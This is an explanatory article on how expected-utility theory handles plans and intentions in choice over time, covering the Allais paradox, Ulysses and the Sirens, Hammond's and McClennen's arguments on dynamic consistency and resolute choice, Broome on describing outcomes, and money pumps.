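# Representing intentions and plans in sequential expected-utility theory

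## Policies, plans and intentions in choice over time

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and much of philosophy. It describes an agent (usually a person, but possibly anything that can weigh options and act) by its beliefs about what will happen and how much it values the possible results. On this account, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest average value, weighting each result by its probability.

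Textbook versions of expected-utility theory concern a single choice. But people also decide things well before they act on them, and the earlier decision then seems to matter in its own right. Someone who decided on Monday to take the Friday train does not usually reconsider on the platform. The theory represents an agent's beliefs and values, but has no separate term for what the agent has already decided. Some theorists think it needs none, because having decided on something is just preferring one complete course of action to the others, while other theorists think this account leaves something out.

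### Expected utility and its axioms

The basic notion is preference between options. An option may be a sure thing or a lottery, meaning a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … 

The utilities come from the agent's preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller whose favourite holiday destination is Cardiff, followed by Bangkok and then Amsterdam. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam has utility 0, and the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

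John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that preferences over lotteries fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C. Independence, the most disputed axiom, means that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then for any option C and any probability p, it likes a lottery giving B with probability p and C otherwise at least as much as one giving A with probability p and C otherwise.

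Many people violate this principle, though it sounds harmless. The French economist Maurice Allais produced the famous example in the 1950s. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

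Many people prefer L2 to L1 and also L3 to L4. No utility function fits both preferences. The first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse. The two pairs differ only in the last column, which is the same within each pair, so by independence that column should not affect the choice.

Independence also applies to choices over time. Lotito illustrates this with a coin toss in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. On tails the agent gets a fixed prize. On heads it gets one of two lotteries, which it must choose before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent faces a plain choice between the two lotteries, and independence implies that it would make the same choice as before. A person with Allais's preferences may not. Offered L3 or L4, he may choose L3 in advance, then want the sure $2,400 when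 he learns that his ticket is one of the first thirty-four. Howard Raiffa made this argument in 1968, and McClennen's defense of resolute choice starts from decision trees of the same kind.

### Trees, policies and Markov decision processes

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree. Squares mark the points where the agent chooses, circles mark the points where chance determines what happens next, and each branch ends in an outcome. A policy specifies what to do at every choice point the agent might reach, including those it would reach only through bad luck. Lotito, like many economists, calls this a "plan". In ordinary speech a plan is much less complete, so it helps to distinguish the two terms.

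Once an agent has a list of policies, the tree turns back into a single choice. Each policy gives a lottery over outcomes, so the agent can rank the policies by expected utility. Such a ranking is called a policy preference. It is usually derived from the value of the outcomes the policies lead to. A primitive policy preference, which favors one policy over another without any such basis, is also conceivable.

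The number of policies grows quickly with the number of choices. A tree with ten separate yes-or-no choice points has 1,024 policies, and nobody plans a life by comparing every policy. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) develops one remedy, cutting the tree short and putting a subjective evaluation at each cut in place of the real consequences. Recent chess programs evaluate positions in roughly this way.

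For long or repeated problems, theorists mostly use a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next given an action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. The process is "Markov" because rewards and transitions depend on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. *(Sequential) decision problems*, a set of online notes, requires that two histories ending in the same state have the same rewards, and defines a policy as stationary if it depends only on the current state. An agent's earlier promise or resolution therefore affects the reward only if the modeller has included it in the state. A history-based utility function instead values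 the whole course of events, including what the agent planned and did earlier.

### Intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes the intention with which someone acts, acting intentionally, and intention for the future. Choice over time mainly concerns the last. Donald Davidson first tried to explain intention through action, but later accepted cases of "pure intending", in which the agent has taken no step at all. For example, a reviewer may intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Some followers of Elizabeth Anscombe disagree, holding that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however slightly. Most writers nevertheless take intention to be a mental state that can exist before the agent acts.

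An intention settles a question. A person may want a trip to the zoo more than anything else she could do on Thursday and still be making up her mind, but she stops deliberating once she forms the intention. The intention also persists, so she doesn't reconsider the trip every hour, and she lets it guide other choices, such as whether to accept lunch across town. Michael Bratman bases a set of rational norms on these two features. An intention may also be incomplete, in that she may not know which bus she'll take or what she'll do if the zoo is closed.

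Intentions seem to differ most from policies in being incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's example of someone writing a good book. The project takes many sessions of work, but skipping any one of them would not have prevented the book. On many days the writer would rather do something else, and giving in every time would leave the book unwritten. The intention to write it rules out giving in every time, but it is compatible with an enormous number of policies. Representing the intention as a preference over policies requires saying whether it favors one of these, favors all of them equally, or leaves them unranked.

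### Ulysses and three ways of choosing

The standard example of choice over time comes from Homer. Ulysses must sail past an island where the Sirens sing so sweetly that sailors want to stay for good. He can have his crew tie him to the mast, and the ship will carry him home with some humiliation. Or he can sail unbound and choose, once he hears the song, whether to continue home or go to the Sirens.

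Before setting out, Ulysses assigns a value of 10 to hearing the song and steering on, 8 to getting home bound to the mast, and 0 to ending up with the Sirens. He also knows that once he hears the song he will want to go to them. His preferences are therefore dynamically inconsistent, because at that later point he no longer prefers the action that his initially best policy specifies for it.

A naive chooser plans without foreseeing this. He compares three policies, worth 8, 0 and 10, and sails unbound because that policy is worth 10. When he hears the song, he chooses again by the preferences he has then and goes to the Sirens, which leaves him with 0.

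A sophisticated chooser works backward from the last choice. If he sails unbound he will go to the Sirens, so sailing unbound is worth 0, and he has himself tied to the mast instead, which is worth 8. The same reasoning applies if he is uncertain what he will do. If he thinks he would steer on with probability p, sailing unbound is worth 10p, and being tied up is still better if p is below 0.8.

A resolute chooser sails unbound, hears the song, and steers on because that was the policy he adopted. He gets 10. The sophisticated chooser gets 2 units less because he can't rely on himself to steer on, so he has himself tied to the mast.

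Lotito works through a tree of the same shape from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a potential addict would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. The three kinds of chooser behave as they do in the Ulysses case. But the resolute answer is much more contentious than the other two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, the conditions for resolute choice do not hold for Ulysses, because his attitudes change on the way; its defenders mostly have in mind agents whose tastes stay the same but who violate independence. More basically, the entry argues that if preference is an all-things-considered judgment of what is most worth choosing, it is hard to see what choosing against one's preference for the sake of a plan could be. If Ulysses cares about keeping to his resolutions, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes. Going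 to the Sirens after resolving not to would then be a different and worse outcome than merely going to them, and he might prefer to steer on at the time. On this reading, the resolute Ulysses has no special way of choosing, and the utilities originally assigned to him were wrong.

The study of changing tastes in this form began with Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz considers a consumer who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and who gives less weight to satisfactions the further off they are. If free to reconsider, the consumer will generally not follow the plan that looks best today, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose the weights are 1 for now, 1/2 for a year away and 1/3 for two years away. Today the consumer prefers a reward of 16 in two years (worth 5.33) to a reward of 10 in one year (worth 5). A year later, the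 larger reward is worth 8 and the smaller one is worth 10, so the consumer prefers the smaller one.

Strotz proved that plans survive reconsideration in general only if the discount rate is constant, so that the weight on a reward t years away is kᵗ for some fixed k. He called this the harmony case. With k at 0.8, the larger reward is worth more both today (10.24 against 8) and next year (12.8 against 10). The usual discounting in an MDP has this form, so it never creates Ulysses's problem by itself.

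Strotz saw two sensible strategies for everyone else. One is to precommit, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast and as people do with insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. He called a consumer who doesn't see the problem a spendthrift. Edward McClennen, who later named and defended resolute choice, discusses Strotz's paper in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) as the origin of the distinction between naive and sophisticated choosers.

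Strotz rejected resolute choice. He thought it irrational to keep to a plan merely because it was once the best one, if it isn't the best one now. He also saw that this leaves the scoring in doubt, since "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". The numbers 10, 8 and 0 are the scores of the Ulysses who hasn't yet heard the song, and the Ulysses who has heard it would score the voyage differently. Saying that the resolute chooser does best therefore requires an argument for using the earlier Ulysses's scores.

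### Three claims about intention and preference

The claim that decision theory can handle intentions may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that every intention comes with a policy preference. If Ulysses intends to steer on, he ranks policies on which he steers on above policies on which he doesn't. This is plausible for intentions that rest on a comparison of outcomes, but less obviously true when someone picks one of two equally good routes. Even if the claim holds without exception, it doesn't follow that intentions are policy preferences, just as fevers come with infections but are not infections.

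A separate claim is that an agent with intentions behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function. This claim has content only if it covers a range of choices, and only with some limit on what may count as an outcome. A single run of choices always fits some utility function, because an observer can rank whatever happened highest. The naive Ulysses, for example, fits a function that ranks the Sirens first. That function fails only when the observer adds other choices, for instance that before sailing he would have chosen being tied to the mast over a direct passage to the Sirens.

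The strongest claim is that an intention is nothing but such a preference. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends a related view, that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. The claim is about the agent's mind, so a good fit with behavior does not establish it. Suppose an observer watches the resolute Ulysses steer for home. The observer can assign utilities that rank home above the island at that moment, and they will fit his behavior perfectly. But Ulysses, if asked, might answer that he badly wanted to go to the Sirens and kept to his resolution anyway.

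The weight Ulysses' answer deserves depends on what a preference is. Some economists treat preferences as only dispositions to choose, so for them the utilities the observer assigns him are all there is to know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, Ulysses may be right and the observer wrong. In *Decision Theory*, Buchak traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two separate lines of thought, one about how people ought to act and the other about what their actions reveal about their minds, and an answer to one can leave the other open.

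When someone replaces an intention with a utility function, the residue is whatever the replacement loses. It could take more than one form. The clearest would be a difference in behavior, where the agent with the intention does something that no agent with the utility function would do. A resolute Ulysses would be an example, provided that his preferences really do change and the outcomes are described correctly.

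What counts as rational could also differ, even where the behavior is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, Bratman, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier all hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do without changing any payoff. The entry takes an example from John Broome. Abraham must either obey God and sacrifice Isaac or refuse and save him, and neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. He sets out for the mountain, then turns back at its foot. Each step is defensible on its own, but he ends up worse off than if he had never set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. One diagnosis is that he abandoned a decision without a reason. A skeptic can reply that the loss of trust is enough to explain what went wrong, and that Abraham's preferences are incomplete, so expected-utility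 theory never applied to him.

Utilities may also leave out information about a person's intentions. Suppose two travellers prefer the train to the bus by the same margin, but one has decided on the train and the other is still thinking. The same utilities fit them both, so nobody could tell from those numbers which of them has stopped checking the bus timetable. Someone who thinks expected-utility theory can capture intentions would answer that checking the timetable is itself a choice, with its own place in the decision tree and its own utility.

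## The view that an intention is a preference over policies

On the reductive view, to decide on Monday to take the Friday train is to prefer the policies on which one takes it, and that preference follows from the value of the outcomes. A defender can accept that deciding changes how often the traveller checks the timetable, but denies that Monday's decision affects what she should do on Friday. A short proof supports the claim that two travellers who have the same stable utilities and respond properly to new information will make the same choice on Friday, even if only one of them decided on Monday.

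### Why the best policy survives reconsideration

Take an agent whose utilities stay fixed and who updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In a decision tree this means that when the agent learns where it is, it drops the branches it can no longer reach and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that they again add up to 1. Let π be a policy with the highest expected utility, and let n be a choice point that the agent may reach while following π. Write P(n) for the probability of reaching n, and V(π | n) for the expected utility, by the updated beliefs, of continuing with π from there. Every course of events either passes through n or misses it, so

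V(π) = P(n)·V(π | n) + R

where R is the contribution of everything that misses n. Now suppose that at n the agent would do better with some other continuation σ. Consider the policy π′ that matches π everywhere except that it switches to σ at n. The switch changes neither the probability of reaching n nor anything on the other branches, so

V(π′) − V(π) = P(n)·[V(σ | n) − V(π | n)] > 0

But then π′ was better than π from the start, so π was not a best policy. A best policy therefore contains a best continuation from every point the agent can reach by following it, so the agent never gains by leaving it.

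Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 0.2 chance of a rail strike, and that the train is worth 10 to her, the bus 6 and staying at home 4. Her best policy is to take the train if it runs and the bus otherwise. This policy is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. If the strike happens, she has no reason to rethink the bus, because staying at home would then be worth 2 less to her. A policy of staying at home during strikes would also have been worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 less on Monday.

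The proof doesn't cover points the agent could reach only by failing to follow the policy. If the traveller is sure she won't oversleep, a policy has the same expected utility whether its instruction for oversleeping is foolish or sensible. She can solve this problem by working backward from the last choices, which gives a policy that is best from every point.

The proof also assumes that what the agent would do at n has no bearing on whether it reaches n or what it finds there. This assumption fails in cases with a reliable predictor, though most ordinary plans involve none. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case in which a box contains $100 only if someone predicted that the agent would take that box alone. He finds that an agent following an attractive form of causal decision theory, which values acts by what they would bring about, can choose a plan that it cannot rationally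 carry out.

### What is left for an intention to do

For an agent of this kind, a plan is a stored answer that she could discard and work out again with the same result, unless there is a tie. If two routes are equally good, working out the answer again gives both, and her earlier choice selects between them. She still loses nothing by switching, because a continuation of equal value leaves the value of the whole policy unchanged. If she has already bought a ticket for one route, the ticket is part of her situation, and the routes no longer tie.

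Ulysses falls outside the proof because his utilities change when he hears the song. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) offers an argument that a defender of the reductive view can use for such cases. In its example, someone plans to watch one episode of a series during a coffee break, but after watching it prefers to watch another. Whether stopping is the better choice depends on the standard. If the standard is her preferences at each moment, it has changed, and her present preferences favor watching two episodes. If the standard is more stable, such as what she values on the whole, then stopping is already best by that standard, and she needs no resolution to justify it. Apart from one special case, the earlier plan doesn't determine what is rational under either standard.

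Agents can also gain from being committed. For example, other people may help only those who want to return the help. MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that an agent in this position should change its preferences, because doing so maximizes by the old ones, and then maximize by the new ones. He holds that acting on a plan or a disposition is rational only where the act itself maximizes. A reductionist can therefore accept that commitment is useful without giving plans any authority of their own. The weak point is the change of preference. Many people can't come to want something just because wanting it would be useful, and they are left with a useful commitment and a later preference for breaking it.

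### Hammond's argument from consistent behavior

The proof above shows that an expected-utility maximizer is dynamically consistent. The economist Peter Hammond argued in the opposite direction. He studied agents like the potential addict in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976), then showed in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) that an agent who behaves consistently in every decision tree must satisfy independence.

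His argument concerns a behavior norm, which is a rule that picks one or more acceptable moves at every choice point of every tree. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, gives three premises:

- Unrestricted domain: the norm covers every logically possible finite tree whose branches end in outcomes of the given kind.
- Consistency: the norm picks the same moves at a choice point whether that point lies inside a larger tree or the agent starts there.
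- Consequentialism: if two trees offer the same set of lotteries over outcomes, the norm leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.

An example from the statistician Leonard Savage makes the third premise attractive. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, since the difference seems small. But he then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. He chooses between the same outcomes either way, and Savage concluded that the man had made an error.

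To derive independence, take any lotteries p, q and r and a probability α. In one tree, chance moves first, giving the agent r with probability 1 − α and a choice between p and q with probability α. In a second tree, the agent chooses at once between two mixtures. Both give r with probability 1 − α, and otherwise one gives p and the other gives q. The two trees offer the same lotteries, so by consequentialism the agent must end up with the same ones in both. By consistency, when the agent reaches the choice in the first tree, it chooses as it would if simply offered p or q. So it accepts the mixture with p over the mixture with q exactly when it accepts p over q, whatever r is.

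If α is 0.34, p is $2,400 for certain and q is a 33/34 chance of $2,500, then setting r to $2,400 gives Allais's choice between L1 and L2, and setting r to $0 gives his choice between L3 and L4. A person with Allais's preferences must therefore violate one of the premises.

Cyclic preferences fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent prefers p to q, q to r, and r to p, but picks p when offered all three. Now suppose it can either take q immediately or choose later between p and r. The same three lotteries are available, so it should end up with p. But at the later choice it prefers r, so it never gets p. The same argument works whichever of the three it picked.

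The three premises thus imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence, and any such ranking satisfies the premises. Hammond adds a continuity condition to get a utility function. This condition excludes, for example, an agent who cares first about the probability of the best outcome and considers the second-best only to break ties.

Hammond's theorem implicitly assumes that preferences are complete, because it requires a norm always to accept at least one move. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kay finds neither a six-day beach vacation with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. A seven-day vacation would be better than the six-day one, but still not better than the course. If she finds both options acceptable in each comparison with the course, Hammond's method records her as indifferent both times, and no transitive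 ranking allows that when she prefers seven days to six. Like Broome's Abraham, Kay therefore seems to settle by deciding something that her preferences left open, and Hammond's theorem excludes her.

Critics mostly reject the second premise. Hammond calls it almost tautological, since an agent who has reached a choice point faces only what lies ahead. But the premise is separability, which McClennen's resolute chooser denies. The economist Mark Machina rejects it too, though he calls it "consequentialism", which can make the debate hard to follow. McClennen observes in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* that Hammond's third premise makes the shape of the tree irrelevant. A sophisticated chooser with Allais's preferences keeps the second premise and gives up the third. Such a person looks only ahead at every choice point but may pay beforehand to remove an option, so the outcome depends on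 how the tree is arranged.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, shows how little standing plans have in this framework. At each choice point the agent forms a plan for the rest of the tree, which may differ from its original plan. Only the first move of each new plan takes effect, so actual behavior is consistent by construction, however often the agent changes its plan. A footnote cites Anscombe and Bratman on intention, but the proof does not use their work.

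### Describing outcomes more finely

In his 1992 paper, Hammond holds that an earlier recommendation has no force later unless the agent remembers it as a resolution that matters ethically. In that case, he says, the description of the outcomes should include the resolution and whether the agent kept it. Reductionists generally respond to apparent departures from expected utility in this way, by arguing that the agent's options were misdescribed.

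The best-known test case comes from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either directly. This already conflicts with expected utility, because if both results have utility 1, a coin toss between them also has utility 1. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that a minute ago his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance.

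If the mother looked only ahead, she would have to agree with Benjamin and with the loser of every later toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. Instead, she chooses the policy of tossing once and abiding by the result, and she still prefers it after the toss, so she is dynamically consistent. But she breaks Hammond's second premise, because she chooses differently after the toss even though her options are the same as before it. Machina concludes that looking only ahead is a mistake for agents like her, since risks they have already run can matter to what comes next.

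The reductionist replies that the mother cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes. If the first has utility 2 and the second has utility 1, and likewise for Benjamin, then tossing and abiding by the result has expected utility ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2, while handing the treat over directly has utility 1. Ignoring the first toss and tossing again also has expected utility 1, if the second toss is no fairer than picking a child. The mother therefore maximizes expected utility by tossing once and abiding by the result.

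This reply is convincing, partly because the new description doesn't mention her plan. If a neighbor had fairly tossed the coin for her before she had thought about it, she would have the same reason to give Abigail the treat. The resolute Ulysses is a harder case, because once his preferences have changed, his only reason to steer on is that he resolved to. To account for him, a reductionist has to include the resolution in the description of the outcome.

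### A utility function for every policy

Nothing in the formalism prevents this. Take any policy π in a finite tree, however strange, and define a history-based utility function:

u(h) = 1 if every choice in history h agrees with π, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

Every history that can result from following π has utility 1, so π has expected utility 1. No history has a higher utility, so π is a best policy. If the agent departs from π at any point it reaches, it gets 0, so it never gains by departing.

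Once the agent has made a mistake, this function no longer ranks its options, because every continuation is worth 0. Setting u(h) to minus the number of choices in h that depart from π fixes this. Each further departure then lowers utility by 1, so the agent should follow π from any point, even after a mistake.

With either function, the resolute Ulysses maximizes expected utility, and so does a traveller who buys a train ticket every Monday and tears it up every Friday. The functions can fit any policy because we construct them from the policy itself. By contrast, the utilities of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam came from one set of choices and could be used to predict others. The 1s and 0s apply only to the histories in one tree, so we can't use them to predict choices in another tree without first stating what the agent would do there.

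Hammond's critics pointed out that a wide enough notion of consequence makes consequentialism a tautology. He agreed, said that the doctrine gets its meaning only from a specific set of outcomes, and would rather people argued about what belongs in that set. This is reasonable, but it creates a difficulty for his own theorem. The first premise requires every logically possible tree, with any outcome at the end of any branch. If one of the outcomes is "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss", that includes an impossible tree in which nobody tosses anything and Abigail still gets the treat after a fair toss. The more of the history a reductionist puts into the outcomes, the fewer trees are left for the proof of independence to use.

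### Broome's limit on distinguishing outcomes

The philosopher John Broome looked for a way to allow good redescriptions and exclude bad ones. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs the argument from his *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences are cyclic and so seem irrational. But Maurice says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore treats these as two different outcomes, which removes the cycle. He ranks home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering last.

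Anyone with cyclic preferences can do the same, so if every distinction is allowed, transitivity no longer rules out any preferences. Broome proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative version allows any distinction but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes when there is no rational ground for a preference. On either version, Maurice has to show that it is rational to mind looking like a coward in this case.

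Some distinctions between outcomes are easy to justify. Mamou reports an example from Amartya Sen in which a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple when the alternative is the big one. This pattern looks cyclic, but taking the big apple is rude when it leaves the host the small one and not when it leaves the orange, which is a good reason to treat the two cases as different outcomes.

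The proposal creates a problem for the reductive view. Many decision theorists hold, following Hume, that no single preference is irrational and that rationality only excludes certain combinations. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that this moderate position is unstable. The axioms exclude nothing unless something limits which outcomes count as different, and his limits all imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. James Dreier tries to avoid this by asking only whether Maurice really cares about what he turned down. If he does, he should be able to say, for example, that he would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, a choice that nobody could offer him. Mamou doubts that preferences about impossible choices can settle the matter, and argues that decision theory assumes the description already includes everything relevant to the agent. On that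 view, the theory provides no test of whether the description is a good one.

The question for intentions is whether having planned an outcome can itself make it rational to prefer that outcome to another. The effects of planning often can. If the traveller has told a friend to meet her train, or bought a ticket she can't refund, she has good reason to treat taking the train as better than it was before. But these effects would matter just as much if she had caused them by accident.

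Broome (2001) argues in a later paper, *Are intentions reasons?*, that intentions are not reasons. If they were, a person could create a reason for doing something unjustified just by deciding to do it. That seems wrong, and if it is, having planned something doesn't by itself make it rational to prefer it. By Broome's test, the resolute Ulysses then can't appeal to his resolution to distinguish between steering on as planned and merely steering on.

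A reductionist might reply that some people value keeping to their plans, and that this is not irrational. Suppose the traveller gets 1 extra unit of utility from any outcome she planned. If she planned to take the train, which is worth 10, and a new bus turns out to be worth 10.5, she will stay with the train, but if the bus is worth 11.5 she will switch. An observer can check whether the same 1 unit fits her other choices. But the bonus also gives her a reason to make plans for things she was going to do anyway, such as having breakfast, and nobody seems to make plans for that reason.

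A penalty for dropping plans avoids that problem but gives her a reason not to plan. If she loses 1 unit of utility whenever she drops a plan, and thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will want to drop this one, making the plan lowers her expected utility by 0.2 units, so she should avoid planning unless it brings some other benefit. Some people do avoid making resolutions for this reason, but others change their plans when circumstances change and don't feel that they have lost anything.

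Broome thinks that intentions have a different kind of force, which comes from a demand for consistency. To be rational, someone who intends an end must intend the means she believes are necessary for it, whether or not the end is good. The traveller who intends to catch the 9:05 and knows that she has to leave at 8:30 can meet this demand by intending to leave at 8:30 or by giving up the 9:05. The demand applies to her intentions taken together, and doesn't rank catching the train above missing it.

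## McClennen's resolute choice

Under Broome's consistency requirement, the traveller may drop a plan whenever she likes, as long as she changes her other intentions to match. McClennen gave plans more weight. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he argued that resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan adopted earlier, can be fully rational even at a point where the agent would have chosen differently had she started there.

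In "Connections", a chapter near the end of his 1990 book, McClennen says that resolute choice solves a problem for people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, such as those with Allais's preferences.

### Four conditions on sequential choice

McClennen split Hammond's argument into smaller assumptions to see which of them an agent could reasonably drop. He calls policies "plans", and his conditions concern which of them the agent finds acceptable. Lotito gives the formal versions, which in plain words come to this:

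- Evaluation by prospects: if a single choice at the start settles everything, the agent ranks policies exactly as it ranks the lotteries they lead to.
- Agreement between choosing a policy and choosing step by step: the agent accepts a policy in a tree exactly when it would accept that policy if one choice at the start put all of it into effect, for instance by setting a machine to make the later moves.
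- Dynamic consistency: at any later point on an acceptable policy, the agent accepts exactly those continuations that belong to policies it accepted at the start.
- Separability: at any later point, the agent accepts exactly those continuations it would accept if the tree began there.

The conditions on later points involve three rankings of the same options: the agent's ranking when she plans, her ranking when she arrives, and her "fresh" ranking, the one she would have if she met the options with no history behind them. Dynamic consistency requires her ranking on arrival to match her ranking when planning, and separability requires it to match the fresh one. For an expected-utility maximizer with stable tastes, the planning and fresh rankings agree, so she can satisfy both conditions. An agent whose planning and fresh rankings disagree has to violate one of the four conditions.

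Like Hammond's premises, the four conditions together imply independence and a complete and transitive ranking. In *Conclusions* (1990), McClennen holds that this does little to support those axioms. Someone who finds violations of independence reasonable can conclude instead that one of the conditions is wrong. In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency* (1990), he writes that the theorem is still useful as a diagnosis, because any agent who violates the axioms but keeps the other three conditions breaks dynamic consistency in some tree.

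### The common ratio tree

For example, in one decision tree the agent gets nothing with probability 0.75 and otherwise chooses between $3,000 for sure and a 0.8 chance of $4,000. From the start of the tree, the policy of taking the sure sum gives her a 0.25 chance of $3,000, and the policy of gambling gives her a 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 chance of $4,000.

Many people would take the $3,000 if they faced the later choice directly, yet prefer the 0.2 chance of $4,000 to the 0.25 chance of $3,000. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people both questions in the 1970s, with the amounts in Israeli pounds, 80% chose the sure sum and 65% chose the 0.2 chance. Economists call this the common ratio effect, because multiplying both winning probabilities by the same number, here 0.25, reverses the preference.

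No expected-utility function fits both preferences. Set u($0) = 0. Preferring the sure sum requires

u($3,000) > 0.8·u($4,000)

and preferring the 0.2 chance requires

0.2·u($4,000) > 0.25·u($3,000)

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8·u($4,000) > u($3,000), which contradicts the first.

A naive chooser with these preferences plans to gamble but takes the $3,000 if she gets the choice, which breaks dynamic consistency. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would take the $3,000, so she doesn't count gambling among her real options. She keeps dynamic consistency and separability, but her choices depend on how the tree is arranged. For example, if a machine could make the later move for her, she would set it to gamble. A resolute chooser plans to gamble and does so. She breaks only separability, because she would have taken the $3,000 if someone had offered her the same two options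 on their own.

Two extra offers show what these differences cost. Lotito works through a version of one of them with slightly different sums. At the start, the agent may take a side bet that pays $3,001 with probability 0.25 and $1 otherwise, settled by the same draw. Whatever the draw, the bet pays $1 more than taking the sure sum would, but she still ranks it below the 0.2 chance of $4,000. The naive chooser turns the bet down because she expects to gamble, then takes the $3,000 anyway and ends up $1 poorer than if she had accepted.

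The other offer is to remove the $3,000 from the later choice for $1, paid in advance. The sophisticated chooser accepts, because a 0.2 chance of $4,000 is worth more to her than a 0.25 chance of $3,000, even after the fee. The naive and resolute choosers decline because they both expect to gamble anyway, though only the resolute chooser will. An expected-utility maximizer who cares only about money wouldn't pay either, because if she prefers the sure sum she wants it to stay available, and if she prefers the gamble she will choose it without paying.

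| Chooser | Plans to | On arrival | Accepts the side bet? | Pays to remove the $3,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | gamble | takes $3,000 | no | no |
| Sophisticated | take $3,000 | takes $3,000 | yes | yes |
| Resolute | gamble | gambles | no | no |

The sophisticated chooser pays $1 and gambles, so whether she wins or loses, she has $1 less than if she had gambled without paying.

### Money pumps and the pragmatic argument

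According to McClennen's *Pragmatic arguments* (1990), a pragmatic argument for an axiom is meant to show that people who violate it sometimes do worse, by their own interests, than they could have. The best-known examples are money pumps. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and holds a ticket to Amsterdam. A trader offers to swap her ticket for one to Bangkok, then one to Cardiff, then one to Amsterdam, charging $1 for each swap. If she accepts every time, she ends up with her original ticket and $3 less. The test is fair, according to *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), only if the trader knows no more than she does.

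McClennen objects in *A critique of the pragmatic arguments*, another chapter of the book, that such arguments assume a naive agent. A sophisticated traveller would see that accepting Cardiff leads back to Amsterdam at a total cost of $3. If trading stops when she refuses an offer, she will pay $1 for the Bangkok ticket, which she prefers to the one she had, and then refuse Cardiff.

Foresight doesn't always protect her, though. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump with three rounds. In each round, the trader offers her the ticket she prefers to the one she holds, even if she has refused before. In the last round she will accept whatever he offers. In the second round, accepting will therefore move her two steps around the cycle and refusing will move her one. She prefers the ticket two steps on, so she will accept then too. In the first round, accepting will bring her back to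 Amsterdam and refusing will leave her with Cardiff, and she prefers Amsterdam. She foresees all this, but still accepts all three offers and loses $3.

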